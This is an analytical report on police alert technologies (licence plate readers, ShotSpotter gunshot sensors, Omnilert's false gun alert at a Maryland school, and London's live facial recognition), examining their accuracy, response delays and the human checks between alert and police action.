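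Oakland has since built a system that tracks investigative tasks, including those left unfinished because of understaffing. Its records are more informative than the "no action taken" entries in Los Angeles, which don't show whether action was unnecessary or staff were unavailable. If the system also covered alerts that the centre wanted to pursue but couldn't, the city could estimate what additional officers would achieve.

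The city could also test its policy with data it already has. For each robbery or shooting involving a known car, investigators could check whether that car had triggered a withheld alert in the preceding hours. If this almost never happened, the policy would do little harm, but if it happened every week, the department would have good reason to send at least some stolen-vehicle alerts to patrol. The records last only 30 days, so someone would have to run the check routinely.

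Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission could have asked for such a test when it reviewed the annual report on 4 June 2026. It voted 5–0 to recommend the report to the city council and found that the cameras' benefits outweighed their costs. The draft minutes, in the commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July, record a discussion of search procedures and of sharing data to investigate illegal dumping, but do not mention the 653,566 alerts that the police had decided not to send to patrol.

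## Gunshot sensors and police dispatch

Oakland withholds most licence plate alerts from its patrol officers but treats every gunshot alert as a top-priority emergency. These alerts come from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, so police can send a car even if nobody calls 911. More than 150 cities have installed it. Its maker, SoundThinking, aims to alert police within a minute of the shot. The patrol car takes longer to arrive, and while its officers search for a victim or a bullet casing, they can't answer other calls.

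### From a bang to a patrol car

Most of Oakland's sensors are about 30 feet above the street. When three of them record a sound like a gunshot, software calculates where it came from by comparing when it reached each one, and estimates how likely it is to be gunfire. If the likelihood is high enough, a short recording goes to the company's review centre, where an analyst listens to it, examines the sound wave and decides whether to alert the police. According to police documents published by the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, the average time from shot to alert is 29 seconds.

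The analyst can reject an alert caused by a firework before it reaches any officer. In the South Australian care homes, by contrast, the monitoring centre's operators passed on alerts without seeing any footage.

An alert gives the address and the number of rounds, and may warn of several gunmen or an automatic weapon. It goes to dispatchers and to officers' phones and patrol car computers. Some Oakland officers set off before a dispatcher assigns them. They cannot reply to an alert in their app, and the police can audit only who logged in, so the app does not show who read an alert but did not go to the scene.

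Chicago, which used ShotSpotter until September 2024, had an extra handoff. An analyst at a police district's support centre saw the alert and contacted the city's emergency call centre, which could already see the same alert. The call centre then dispatched a car.

In New York in June 2023, most of the time between a gunshot and the first police car's arrival came after the alert. On average, the alert took 43 seconds, dispatch another 50 seconds and the drive three minutes, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in 2024. An instant alert would have cut the total, about four and a half minutes, by less than a sixth.

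### How often officers found evidence

Officers who responded to the alerts usually found no evidence of gunfire. The Chicago figures below come from the city's Office of Inspector General report *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), and the Oakland figures come from its police department's annual reports.

| City and period | Alerts | What police recorded | Share of alerts |
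|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 | 4,556 likely gun crimes | 9% |
| New York, June 2023 | 940 | 122 confirmed shootings | 13% |
| Oakland, 2024 | 6,280 | 1,234 firearm crime reports | 20% |
| Oakland, 2025 | 4,605 | 786 firearm crime reports | 17% |

The cities used different tests, so the table doesn't show that Oakland's sensors were the most accurate. Chicago's 9% is also based on counting 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome as if officers had found nothing. Leaving these out raises the share to 10.9%, which may be fairer because the data included 8,379 alerts marked as duplicates, and many of the alerts with no outcome may be among them.

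In New York, 771 of the 940 alerts (82%) were "unconfirmed", meaning that officers found no evidence either way. Officers classed only 47 (5%) as "unfounded", for instance because the noise came from firecrackers. The share of alerts caused by real gunfire could therefore have been anywhere from 13% to 95%.

New York's police argued that the share of alerts confirmed as shootings is a poor measure because officers can't always recover evidence, and later investigation may confirm more shootings. SoundThinking also said the audit used the wrong measures, according to Smart Cities Dive. An unconfirmed alert may still be correct, since a gunman can pick up the casings or fire a revolver, which doesn't eject them. New York also accepts a 911 call about the shooting as confirmation, so alerts about shootings that nobody else reported are the hardest to confirm, though they are potentially the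 most useful.

Even a correct alert can leave officers with nothing to do. They spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert and 20 on each unfounded one, for a total of about 427 hours in the month. This total assumes one officer per alert and would double with two. The police replied that officers already on patrol answer the alerts, so the city pays no overtime. But those officers could have been answering other calls.

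New York's contract required a performance score of at least 90%, but false alerts could raise the score. The formula divided the number of alerts by the total of those alerts and the shootings that the system missed or wrongly dismissed. In Manhattan in February 2022, there were 105 alerts and 30 such shootings, so the score was 78%. Another 100 false alerts would have raised it to 87%. If 13% of the 105 alerts were real, the system caught about 14 of 44 shootings, or about a third.

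Responding to alerts can also harm the people officers meet. The Chicago Office of Inspector General matched 1,056 alerts to at least one documented stop, and officers recovered guns in 152 of these cases. It also examined 72 other stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter and found ten in which officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for stopping or searching someone, even though they weren't responding to a particular alert. In March 2021, an officer responding to an alert shot and killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo.

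### How alerts delayed other 911 calls

Chicago introduced the sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, used this staggered rollout to study how the sensors affected police response to 911 calls about other emergencies. They found that dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

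The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in districts that received sensors with the change over the same period in districts without them. This removes the effects of citywide trends and lasting differences between districts. The method assumes that response times in the two groups would have changed in parallel without the sensors, and the researchers found little sign of diverging trends in the year before the sensors arrived.

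A 2024 draft by Topper and Ferrazares covers the most urgent 911 calls from 2016 to 2022, excluding the sensor alerts themselves. Dispatch normally took about 5 minutes and arrival about 13. The sensors added roughly one minute to dispatch times and two to arrival times. Only about 3% of these calls led to an arrest, so a 9% reduction in arrests means about one fewer for every 370 calls.

This happened because the sensors added urgent work for a fixed number of officers. Chicago officers answered about 70 sensor alerts a day, which doubled the number of gunfire reports they answered. Each alert took about 20 minutes at the scene and, according to later records, an average of 3.35 officers, for a total of more than 75 officer-hours a day. The alerts had the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls, so dispatchers could not put them off until other callers had received help.

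A small increase in work can cause a large delay when officers are already busy. Suppose ten patrol cars receive 16 calls an hour at random times, and each call occupies one car for an average of half an hour. The cars are busy 80% of the time, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 6 minutes for a free one. One extra half-hour job every hour raises the average wait to nearly 11 minutes, although the cars are still free 15% of the time. (The formula assumes that job lengths vary widely and that dispatchers take calls in order.)

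In Chicago, the sensors slowed dispatch by 27% when a district had fewer officers than usual and by 14% when it had more. They barely changed arrival times between 7 am and 3 pm, when there were fewest alerts, but added nearly three minutes between 3 pm and 11 pm. Within districts that already had sensors, each additional alert in a day added about 6 seconds to the average dispatch time and 8 seconds to the average arrival time.

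By those figures, six alerts per district per day would add only 36 seconds to dispatch times and 48 seconds to arrival times, roughly half of the total effect or less. Another change around the same time may account for part of the rest. For instance, many districts opened police support centres within months of receiving sensors, though the effect remained after adjusting for them.

The exact size of the delay is uncertain for two other reasons. About 45% of the arrival times were missing, probably because officers had not reported reaching the scene, but the dispatch times were complete and also showed a delay. The results became much less certain when Topper and Ferrazares left out the districts that never had sensors, although the estimates still pointed towards a delay. The overall finding is convincing because the delays were largest when officers were scarce and alerts were frequent.

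Police also took 69 seconds longer to reach calls for emergency medical services, and Chicago ambulance crews wait for police if a scene might be dangerous. The study did not measure ambulance arrival times or deaths, so it can't show how many patients were treated later.

### Victims nobody reported

Slower responses to other calls might be worth accepting if the alerts saved wounded people who would otherwise get no help. In 2024, Oakland police linked alerts to 125 shooting cases, including 23 homicides. They believe several victims survived because help came quickly, in some cases within two minutes. Oakland's ambulance crews often wait until officers say a scene is safe, so victims can be treated sooner when police arrive early, even if paramedics receive no alert.

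Neither of Oakland's last two annual reports gives an average response time, so it is unclear whether the two-minute cases are typical. The police also said that residents had not reported 97% of the 2024 alerts as gunfire. That figure includes any false alerts, which nobody would have reported, so it doesn't show that the sensors found thousands of shootings police would have missed. The police had also looked only for nearby calls logged as "shots fired", and a call about a wounded person might have been labeled differently. They did not say in how many of the 125 cases nobody called 911.

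A widely cited estimate that residents report only about 12% of gunfire has a similar problem. The economists Carr and Doleac based it on gunfire counts from ShotSpotter, so false detections would make the true reporting rate higher than 12%. Much gunfire surely goes unreported, but the amount is hard to measure with a system whose accuracy is in question.

The evidence that police reach gunfire faster with sensors is stronger. New York officers arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after a sensor alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. The police argued the true advantage was larger because people may hesitate before calling. The comparison also leaves out the 43 seconds it took to produce an alert, so the sensors' full advantage depends on how long callers waited.

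SoundThinking's 2026 article *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* collects results from other cities. In Camden, New Jersey, police reached gunshot patients in an average of 3.7 minutes when the system had detected the shooting and 5.4 minutes when it had not. In Kansas City, alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call, and a year-long pilot in Durham cut the median response time by 1.2 minutes. Results in Milwaukee were mixed. The company chose these studies to defend its product, but independent researchers did most of the work, and an advantage of a minute or two in several cities is unlikely to be a coincidence.

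A minute or two can matter a great deal to someone who is bleeding. The University of Chicago Crime Lab compared shootings near the borders between districts with and without sensors. After the sensors were installed, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower on the side that had them. The overall rate was 17%. Applied to 2,124 shootings in 2023, that difference would mean about 85 lives saved.

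That estimate is uncertain. The researchers put the chance of such a benefit at about three in four, and they published the estimate in a newspaper opinion article shortly before Chicago ended its contract. The death rate could also fall without more lives being saved, if sensors led police to people with minor wounds who would not otherwise have appeared in the records. But the Camden result makes it plausible that alerts save some lives, and even a small fraction of 85 would be an important benefit.

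Faster police response has not clearly reduced gunfire. Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn’t reduce crime* describes criminologist Eric Piza's research in Kansas City and Chicago, which found quicker detection and police arrival but no improvement in public safety. Topper and Ferrazares likewise found no lasting change in the number of gun arrests, solved gun crimes or gun victims. These results are compatible with the Crime Lab's estimate, because a faster response could save shooting victims without preventing shootings.

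The sensors may also change how residents respond to gunfire. After St Louis installed them, 911 calls reporting shots fell by about 30%, according to a study cited by the Chicago Office of Inspector General. In Pittsburgh, a 2025 report by the city controller found that such calls had halved since the programme began. Gunfire may have declined, but some residents may have stopped calling because they assumed the sensors had detected it. This reliance is dangerous when the sensors miss a shot, because the shot may then go unreported.

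Oakland's police analysed 595 shootings for 2025, of which 534 happened inside the gunshot sensors' coverage area. The sensors produced no alert for 181 of those, about a third, according to figures published by the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission. The police highlight a much smaller number of misses, 45, or 8% of all 595 shootings. That figure excludes cases where officers found no casings, cases on holidays and cases with environmental factors that might explain the miss. Some of the missed shootings may have happened indoors, where the sensors can't be expected to work well. But a wounded person needs help whatever the reason for the miss, so residents should keep calling 911.

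### Chicago after the sensors went off

Chicago turned off its sensors in September 2024, despite opposition from most of the city council. In May 2026, the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compared police response times for the most urgent non-gunshot calls in the six months before and after the shutdown. Response times fell by 4.2 minutes in police beats (the small areas that make up a district) that had used sensors, and by about two minutes in other beats.

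SoundThinking and City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* both objected that the first period was mostly summer and the second mostly winter, when Chicago has less crime. They are right that nobody should attribute the full 4.2-minute improvement to the shutdown, especially since response times also improved in areas that never had sensors.

The project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the first nine months of 2025, which largely controls for seasonal differences. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes in the former sensor beats and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The difference is about one and a quarter minutes, although SoundThinking had said that a year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect. It is somewhat smaller than the delay Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors were introduced, but the improvement after their removal supports that result.

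The analysis still doesn't prove that the shutdown made police faster. Violent crime fell by 11% in the former sensor beats over the same period, which could have freed officers for other calls regardless of the sensors. Robert Vargas, who led the analysis, told a council committee that it was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

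The analysis also leaves out the response to gunfire. In WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026), Vargas said he could not compare response times for gunshots because police records did not always distinguish sensor alerts from 911 calls. But SoundThinking, citing Chicago police data for 2019 to 2024, says officers responded about 2.4 minutes faster to gun violence when only sensors reported it than when only callers did. Both findings can be true, because the sensors could have brought officers to shootings sooner while delaying their response to other emergencies, such as burglaries or heart attacks.

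Homicides fell by 32% in the former sensor beats between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period of 2025. This is good evidence against predictions that the shutdown would cause a surge in killings. It doesn't show that the shutdown saved lives, because the city had expanded its violence prevention programmes and homicides could have fallen even further with the sensors on. Peter Chico, a council member and former police officer whose ward had some of the largest improvements in response times, still wants a detection system. "What about when there are no calls?" he asked WTTW News. Comparing 911 response times can't settle this question, because the data exclude shootings that nobody calls in. Hospital and death records could show whether more shooting victims now die before help reaches them.

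Chicago has been looking for a replacement for ShotSpotter. WTTW News reported that the city's requirements include citywide coverage, 95% accuracy and a location within 60 seconds. By mid-2026 the city had not selected a system, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department*. A citywide system would send alerts to officers in ten districts that did not receive them before, though probably fewer per district than in the original ones, because the city had put its first sensors where gun violence was worst. If the city gives alerts top priority again without adding officers, other callers will probably wait longer, particularly in the evening. The city could limit the delay by giving some alerts a lower priority when few cars are free, but someone may have been wounded even when the sensors detect only a single shot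 and nobody reports it.

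## A cancelled gun alert at a Maryland high school

On 20 October 2025, camera software mistook a crisp packet in a student's hand for a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Trained safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but 17 minutes later police arrived, pointed guns at the student and handcuffed him.

### Who checks the picture and who only hears about it

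The software, Gun Detect, comes from Omnilert, which also sells emergency notification systems. The county's public schools adopted it in 2023. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) described the deployment as the largest of its kind in the United States. The software runs on the schools' existing security cameras, which number 7,000 according to the school system and 9,500 according to a state investigator. The three-year contract costs $2.6 million.

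Gun Detect searches camera frames for people and the objects around them. When an object looks enough like a firearm, Omnilert's monitoring staff review the image. If they think it shows a gun, they forward it to the school system's Department of School Safety with a short video and the camera's location, according to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The department then either validates the alert and calls the police or cancels it, which should end the response.

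An alert therefore has to pass two human checks before the school system calls the police, but other people receive it before the second check is finished. Fifteen people got the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police, and only a few of them were responsible for deciding whether it was real. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that other administrators and staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", which leaves unclear whether a principal should lock the doors, look out of the window or do nothing.

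The checks are essential because few alerts need a police response. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students involved, puts the number of false positives at 12 a day; at that rate, sending police to every one would have brought armed officers to a school every two hours on average.

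Most of the alerts were probably false, but the Inspector General's 1% figure alone doesn't show how many. An alert about the holstered gun of a school's own police officer, for example, would be correct but would not require a call to the police. Some news reports, including WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, go slightly too far when they turn the figure into a false positive rate of more than 99%.

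Twelve alerts a day is a light load for a central office. The county has well over a hundred schools, so a typical principal would see fewer than one a week. A principal gets little practice in judging alerts, unlike a nurse surrounded by bedside alarms, and may take each one very seriously.

### From 7:04 to 7:23 p.m.

The times below come from the school system, except the 7:21 dispatch time, which comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

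| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 | School and police staff receive the alert, which Omnilert's reviewers have approved |
| 7:05–7:06 | The school system's head of safety, a school safety manager and a police school-safety liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to Kenwood's school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
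| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with three friends for a lift home from football practice. He had finished his Doritos and put the packet in his pocket, so the officers could not see the object that had set off the alert. Allen told The Banner that the officers pointed guns at him and yelled at him to get on the ground. They then handcuffed him, bent him over the bonnet of a police car and searched him.

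Accounts differ on what happened to his friends. The students allege that officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* says police detained all four but searched only one. It also places the cancellation after the search, which must be a mistake because the school system, Omnilert and the students all say the cancellation came first.

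### What each handoff left out

The principal received the alert without clear instructions on how to respond. The school system's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by contacting the school resource officer, then corrected this later that week, saying that administrators should work directly with central security staff. If a spokesperson could get the rule wrong days after the event, a principal who thought a student had a gun could easily do the same.

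The cancellation then went out as a separate text message. The principal had opened the alert on a phone, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to The Banner, the Inspector General found that zooming in on the student's hand could cause someone to miss the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had cleared the grounds.

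This explains how someone could miss a message that popped up at 7:06, but it explains a call at 7:17 less convincingly. The students allege that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, in which case the second message was already on the phone. It is also unclear when the principal tried to reach safety staff. If that was before 7:17, the principal had tried the correct route and got no answer, so the central office would also have failed.

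In either case, the arrangement depended on people reading two messages and connecting them. Omnilert has pointed out that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation, but sending a message doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. Marking the image itself as cancelled would be safer, because anyone who opened the link after 7:06 or received a screenshot would then see the alert's status.

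According to the lawsuit, the principal sent a screenshot to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. The students' complaint also quotes the principal's later text to the officer, "thanks for checking". If the quotation is accurate, the principal may have meant the screenshot as a request to check something. By the time patrol officers responded, it had become a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", although nobody at the school had reported seeing a weapon except on a screen.

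The police department had the information it needed to stop the response. Ten of its staff had received the alert, and one of its sergeants had helped cancel it 15 minutes before the dispatch. But the precinct apparently did not check the alert's status, and none of the ten called off the police cars.

The officers may have known where the report had come from. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that one of them told the students "AI is not the best", so at least one had found out by the end of the search. The students also allege that the officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. The police department said at the time that its officers had responded appropriately "based on the information provided". That defence is reasonable if they had only a report of an armed person, but much weaker if they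 also had a picture of a boy holding a packet of crisps.

### Did human review work as designed?

Omnilert said after the incident that its system had "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for a quick decision. Myriam Rogers, then the schools superintendent, agreed that the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*. They have a good case for the two minutes from 7:04 to 7:06, when three people looked at the alert and made the right decision.

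However, the first human check had already failed, because Omnilert's staff had approved the image. The company blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen was holding it, and said that most people would still think it looked like a gun. Allen said the image police showed him looked like a bag of crisps. The three officials who cancelled the alert thought so too, according to the lawsuit. Omnilert has declined to release the picture, citing its privacy policy, so the public can't judge how understandable the mistake was.

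The lawsuit also says the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. A principal who saw that number might well have read it as a 90% chance that a student had a gun, although fewer than 1 in 100 alerts required the police.

Omnilert said its involvement ended once staff had marked the event as resolved, but by then the system had sent an alarming picture to the phones of people who had no part in the decision but could call the police. The students say the school system had configured alerts to go to administrators and police as soon as Omnilert approved them. Rogers, by contrast, said emergency responders receive the information after someone has verified a credible threat.

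Sending each alert to so many people makes an eventual mistake likely, even if all of them are careful. Suppose there are 12 alerts every day and each goes to 15 people, as at Kenwood. That makes about 65,700 notifications a year. If each recipient had only a 1 in 50,000 chance of reporting a rejected alert to the police, it would still happen about 1.3 times a year.

By November 2026 Omnilert had changed its tone. It apologised for the students' fear in a statement to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That rule is right, but at Kenwood it depended entirely on each recipient noticing and obeying the cancellation. Roseville's compulsory checks on licence plate alerts did not rely on anyone noticing a second message.

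### The Inspector General's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after complaints that the system was ineffective and flagged students of colour more than others. Allen and his three friends are Black. In its November 2025 report, the office concluded that the software had shown no bias, because it analyses moving objects and does not use race or gender.

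Contrary to the popular account, investigators also said the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, and not to the crisp packet itself. This differs slightly from Omnilert's explanation, which included the colours on the packet.

The finding on bias is limited because software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for example if its training images showed some groups less often. Testing for this would require comparing the rates of false alerts for Black and white students, after adjusting for how often the cameras record each group. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which no test of the software could answer.

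Investigators were more critical of the training. The school system told them that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the alert system went live, but it had no attendance records to prove this. Investigators found that staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had received no individual training. They also found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police become involved, which could create dangerous situations, according to WMAR-2 News.

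That loss of control matters because, under the school system's rules, only the Department of School Safety was supposed to decide whether to call the police about an alert. Engel said that the principal "overrides" the cancellation and asked whether the principal had that authority. The procedure did not give it to principals. But "override" implies a deliberate choice, and the principal told investigators that they had not seen the cancellation.

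The office recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. It also recommended training senior school staff and the police twice a year. Cutting the number of recipients would probably help most, because someone who never receives a rejected alert can't pass it on.

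### Waiting for the second check

Vendors can reduce false alarms by having their staff review each detection before alerting the customer. ShotSpotter's analysts do this for gunshot alerts. Omnilert's staff also reviewed the detection at Kenwood, but they approved it even though the object was a crisp packet.

A vendor's reviewers see images from many places, so they should get much more practice at judging them than a principal does. But they don't know the school, so they may not realise that football practice has just finished or that the drama club is rehearsing with a prop. They may also prefer to forward anything doubtful. Omnilert says its system sends on anything that could be a firearm because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". So someone at the school system still has to check the alert again.

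The school system could have kept both checks and told the principal only if the second one confirmed the threat. At Kenwood, that would have delayed the principal's alert by about two minutes. In a real attack, someone might die in that time, and a principal who knew immediately could lock the doors. A compromise would be to alert principals at once with instructions, such as to keep students indoors and wait for the safety office's decision before calling anyone.

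The principal's call would have been a poor backup if the gun had been real. The first officer arrived two minutes after the 7:21 dispatch, so if the reviewers had called the police at 7:06, an officer could have reached the school before 7:10. Reviewers can also cancel an alert wrongly, so a principal who disagrees should be able to object to them directly.

Entrance scanners avoid some of these handoffs. Baltimore City's schools, a separate system, signed a $5.5 million deal for Evolv's walk-through weapons scanners, Parker and Pryce reported in The Baltimore Sun. A guard beside the scanner can look in a student's bag without sending a picture to anyone. Scanners can also find hidden guns, which cameras can't see. Omnilert's cameras did not detect a concealed gun before the fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. But a scanner at the door would not have helped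 anyone judge what a student was holding on a bench outside, and Evolv has also faced reports of failures.

### Retraining, Parkville and the lawsuit

The school system first responded by reminding people of the rules. It promised to cover Omnilert notifications in its annual safety training and told administrators to take concerns to the head of school safety or the executive director of schools. The police would remind school resource officers what to do after hours. By late November, the school system said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners, and would adopt the Inspector General's recommendations.

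Julian Jones, the county councilman who had demanded a review, praised both agencies' response. He said they had shown him cases in which Omnilert captured information that "helped prevent bad outcomes", but nobody has published the details. Jones, a former fire chief, had earlier said that very bad events have multiple failure points. Retraining principals addresses only some of them. It would not help a dispatcher find out that an alert had been cancelled, and its effect is likely to fade if principals rarely see alerts.

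On 7 November 2025, two days after a staff meeting on safety, police responded to a possible gun at Parkville High School, another school in the county. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the case as another Omnilert alert. Staff moved students while officers searched, and Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025) reports that the officers found no weapon. If the school system followed its procedure, its safety staff must have validated the alert before the police came. In that case, the retraining could not have prevented the false alarm, because the handoffs worked and the reviewers either misjudged the image or could not rule out a gun.

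Maryland is also conducting a two-year study of methods for detecting deadly weapons in middle and high schools and reporting them rapidly to the police, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). The study's published reports will leave out information about individual schools and school systems, so they won't show how often Baltimore County's alerts are wrong.

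Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. The students allege negligence, false arrest and unreasonable search, among other things. They want damages and a court order to stop the schools from using Gun Detect or similar systems until the schools have adequate procedures. The court has not ruled on the claims. The school system and the police declined to comment, and Omnilert said it would respond in court.

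In *Omnilert*, a Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law web page about the case, the students' lawyers propose that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, that dispatchers be required to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers be told when a call started with an AI alert. These changes could have stopped the police response at Kenwood, but only if the dispatcher could tell that a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" was about the alert from 7:04. The school resource officer would have had to say so, or the system would have had to match the report to the alert by time and place.

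The lawyers also want the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This should apply only when the alert is the sole evidence of a gun. A principal who sees a student holding a gun should call 911 at once, whatever the safety office has decided about the picture.

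## Facial recognition alerts sent to police officers in the street

When a facial recognition camera flags someone on a London street, the officers who respond are already nearby, and answering alerts is part of their assignment. The officers who handcuffed Taki Allen, by contrast, had driven to his school on a second-hand report of a picture.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with photographs of people the police are looking for. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, mostly runs it from marked vans. In October 2025 it also fixed 15 cameras to street furniture in Croydon, south London, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*.

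### From the watchlist to the stop

The Met draws up a new watchlist no more than 24 hours before each deployment and deletes it afterwards, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Garbett (2026), a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology, lists who can be on it in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*. They include people wanted by the courts, sex offenders under supervision and people subject to court orders. By May 2026 the list held about 17,000 people, mostly in photographs taken in custody, according to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. Making a new list each time reduces the problem of outdated records that Los Angeles had with licence plates, but outdated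 entries in the source databases can still end up on the list.

The software turns each passing face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to every face on the watchlist. A score at or above a set threshold produces an alert. Under the College of Policing's national guidance, *Live facial recognition*, trained staff then review the alert and decide whether to act. The reviewer compares the camera image with the watchlist photograph. If they seem to show the same person, officers in the street stop that person and check who they are.

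The threshold has to be strict because the software makes so many comparisons. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of deployments, records an estimated 18,285 faces at Ilford in east London on 6 January, against a watchlist of 16,843. That is about 308 million comparisons. If one in a million had wrongly reached the threshold, officers would have received about 300 false alerts in six hours. They received 12 alerts, all recorded in the log as correct.

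The Straits Times describes a deployment in Victoria where the first alert reached an officer in the van within an hour. Officers nearby questioned a man briefly and let him go, because the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. About half an hour later, after a second alert, two officers stopped a man in a grey hoodie and handcuffed him.

Some officers now also carry devices that let them run facial recognition searches themselves. Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices* describes a trial with 100 officers that began on 17 November 2026. In that trial, the officer chooses whom to photograph, so the encounter doesn't start with an alert.

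### Ten false alerts in a year

The Met had not published a 2026 annual report by early November, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The most complete figures therefore cover the year to September 2025 and come from Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, and The Straits Times. The calendar-year figures come from Garbett and from Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

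| | Year to September 2025 | Calendar year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 231 |
| Faces scanned | over 3 million | 4.2 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | – |
| False alerts | 10 | – |
| Arrests | 962 | 1,130 |
| No further action | – | 925 |

About 99.5% of the alerts were correct, compared with 29% of Roseville's licence plate alerts. The Met prefers to say that 0.0003% of the faces scanned produced a false alert. That figure is also accurate, but an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know what share of alerts are correct.

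Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly matched and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Eight of the ten were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 times if the share was half, and about once in 300 if it was a third.

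The closest figure to an action rate for the full year is 46%, the number of arrests divided by the number of alerts. A better calculation is possible from the log for the first four deployments of 2026, which produced 33 alerts. Officers made 15 arrests, took some other action four times and took no action 14 times, giving an action rate of 58%. In the log, 32 of the 33 alerts are listed as confirmed matches. Confirming a match normally requires an identity check, so officers probably spoke to nearly everyone flagged by the cameras.

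"No action" may therefore often mean that officers stopped someone, as they did the first man in Victoria, and found no reason to go further. Garbett says this happened to 925 people in 2025. If that total comes from the same column of the log, it may include some people whom nobody stopped. Big Brother Watch (2025) points out that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some were on the list because of court conditions, and checking them can be useful even if they are obeying those conditions, but police still stopped hundreds of people who had done nothing new.

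The arrest figures may also include arrests that no alert caused. Suffolk police recorded four arrests across three deployments in August 2026, two of them on a day with no alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. If the Met counts arrests the same way, fewer than 46% of its alerts led to an arrest.

### Forty-two alerts in 2018 and 2019

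*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) shows what can happen between an alert and a stop. It covers six earlier trial deployments in Stratford, Soho and Romford. A researcher sat with the officers reviewing alerts, talked to officers in the street and attended the briefings.

| What happened | Number of alerts |
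|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

Officers tried to stop someone after 26 of the 42 alerts (62%), which is close to the action rate in the 2026 log. But only eight of the 22 people they reached had been correctly matched to the watchlist, whereas nearly all the matches in the 2026 log were correct.

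News reports said the system was 81% inaccurate, a figure that appears in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019). The errors in that figure include the 20 alerts whose accuracy nobody established, because officers either rejected the match or lost the person. The Met criticised the findings, although Fussey and Murray say it had declined to respond to a draft.

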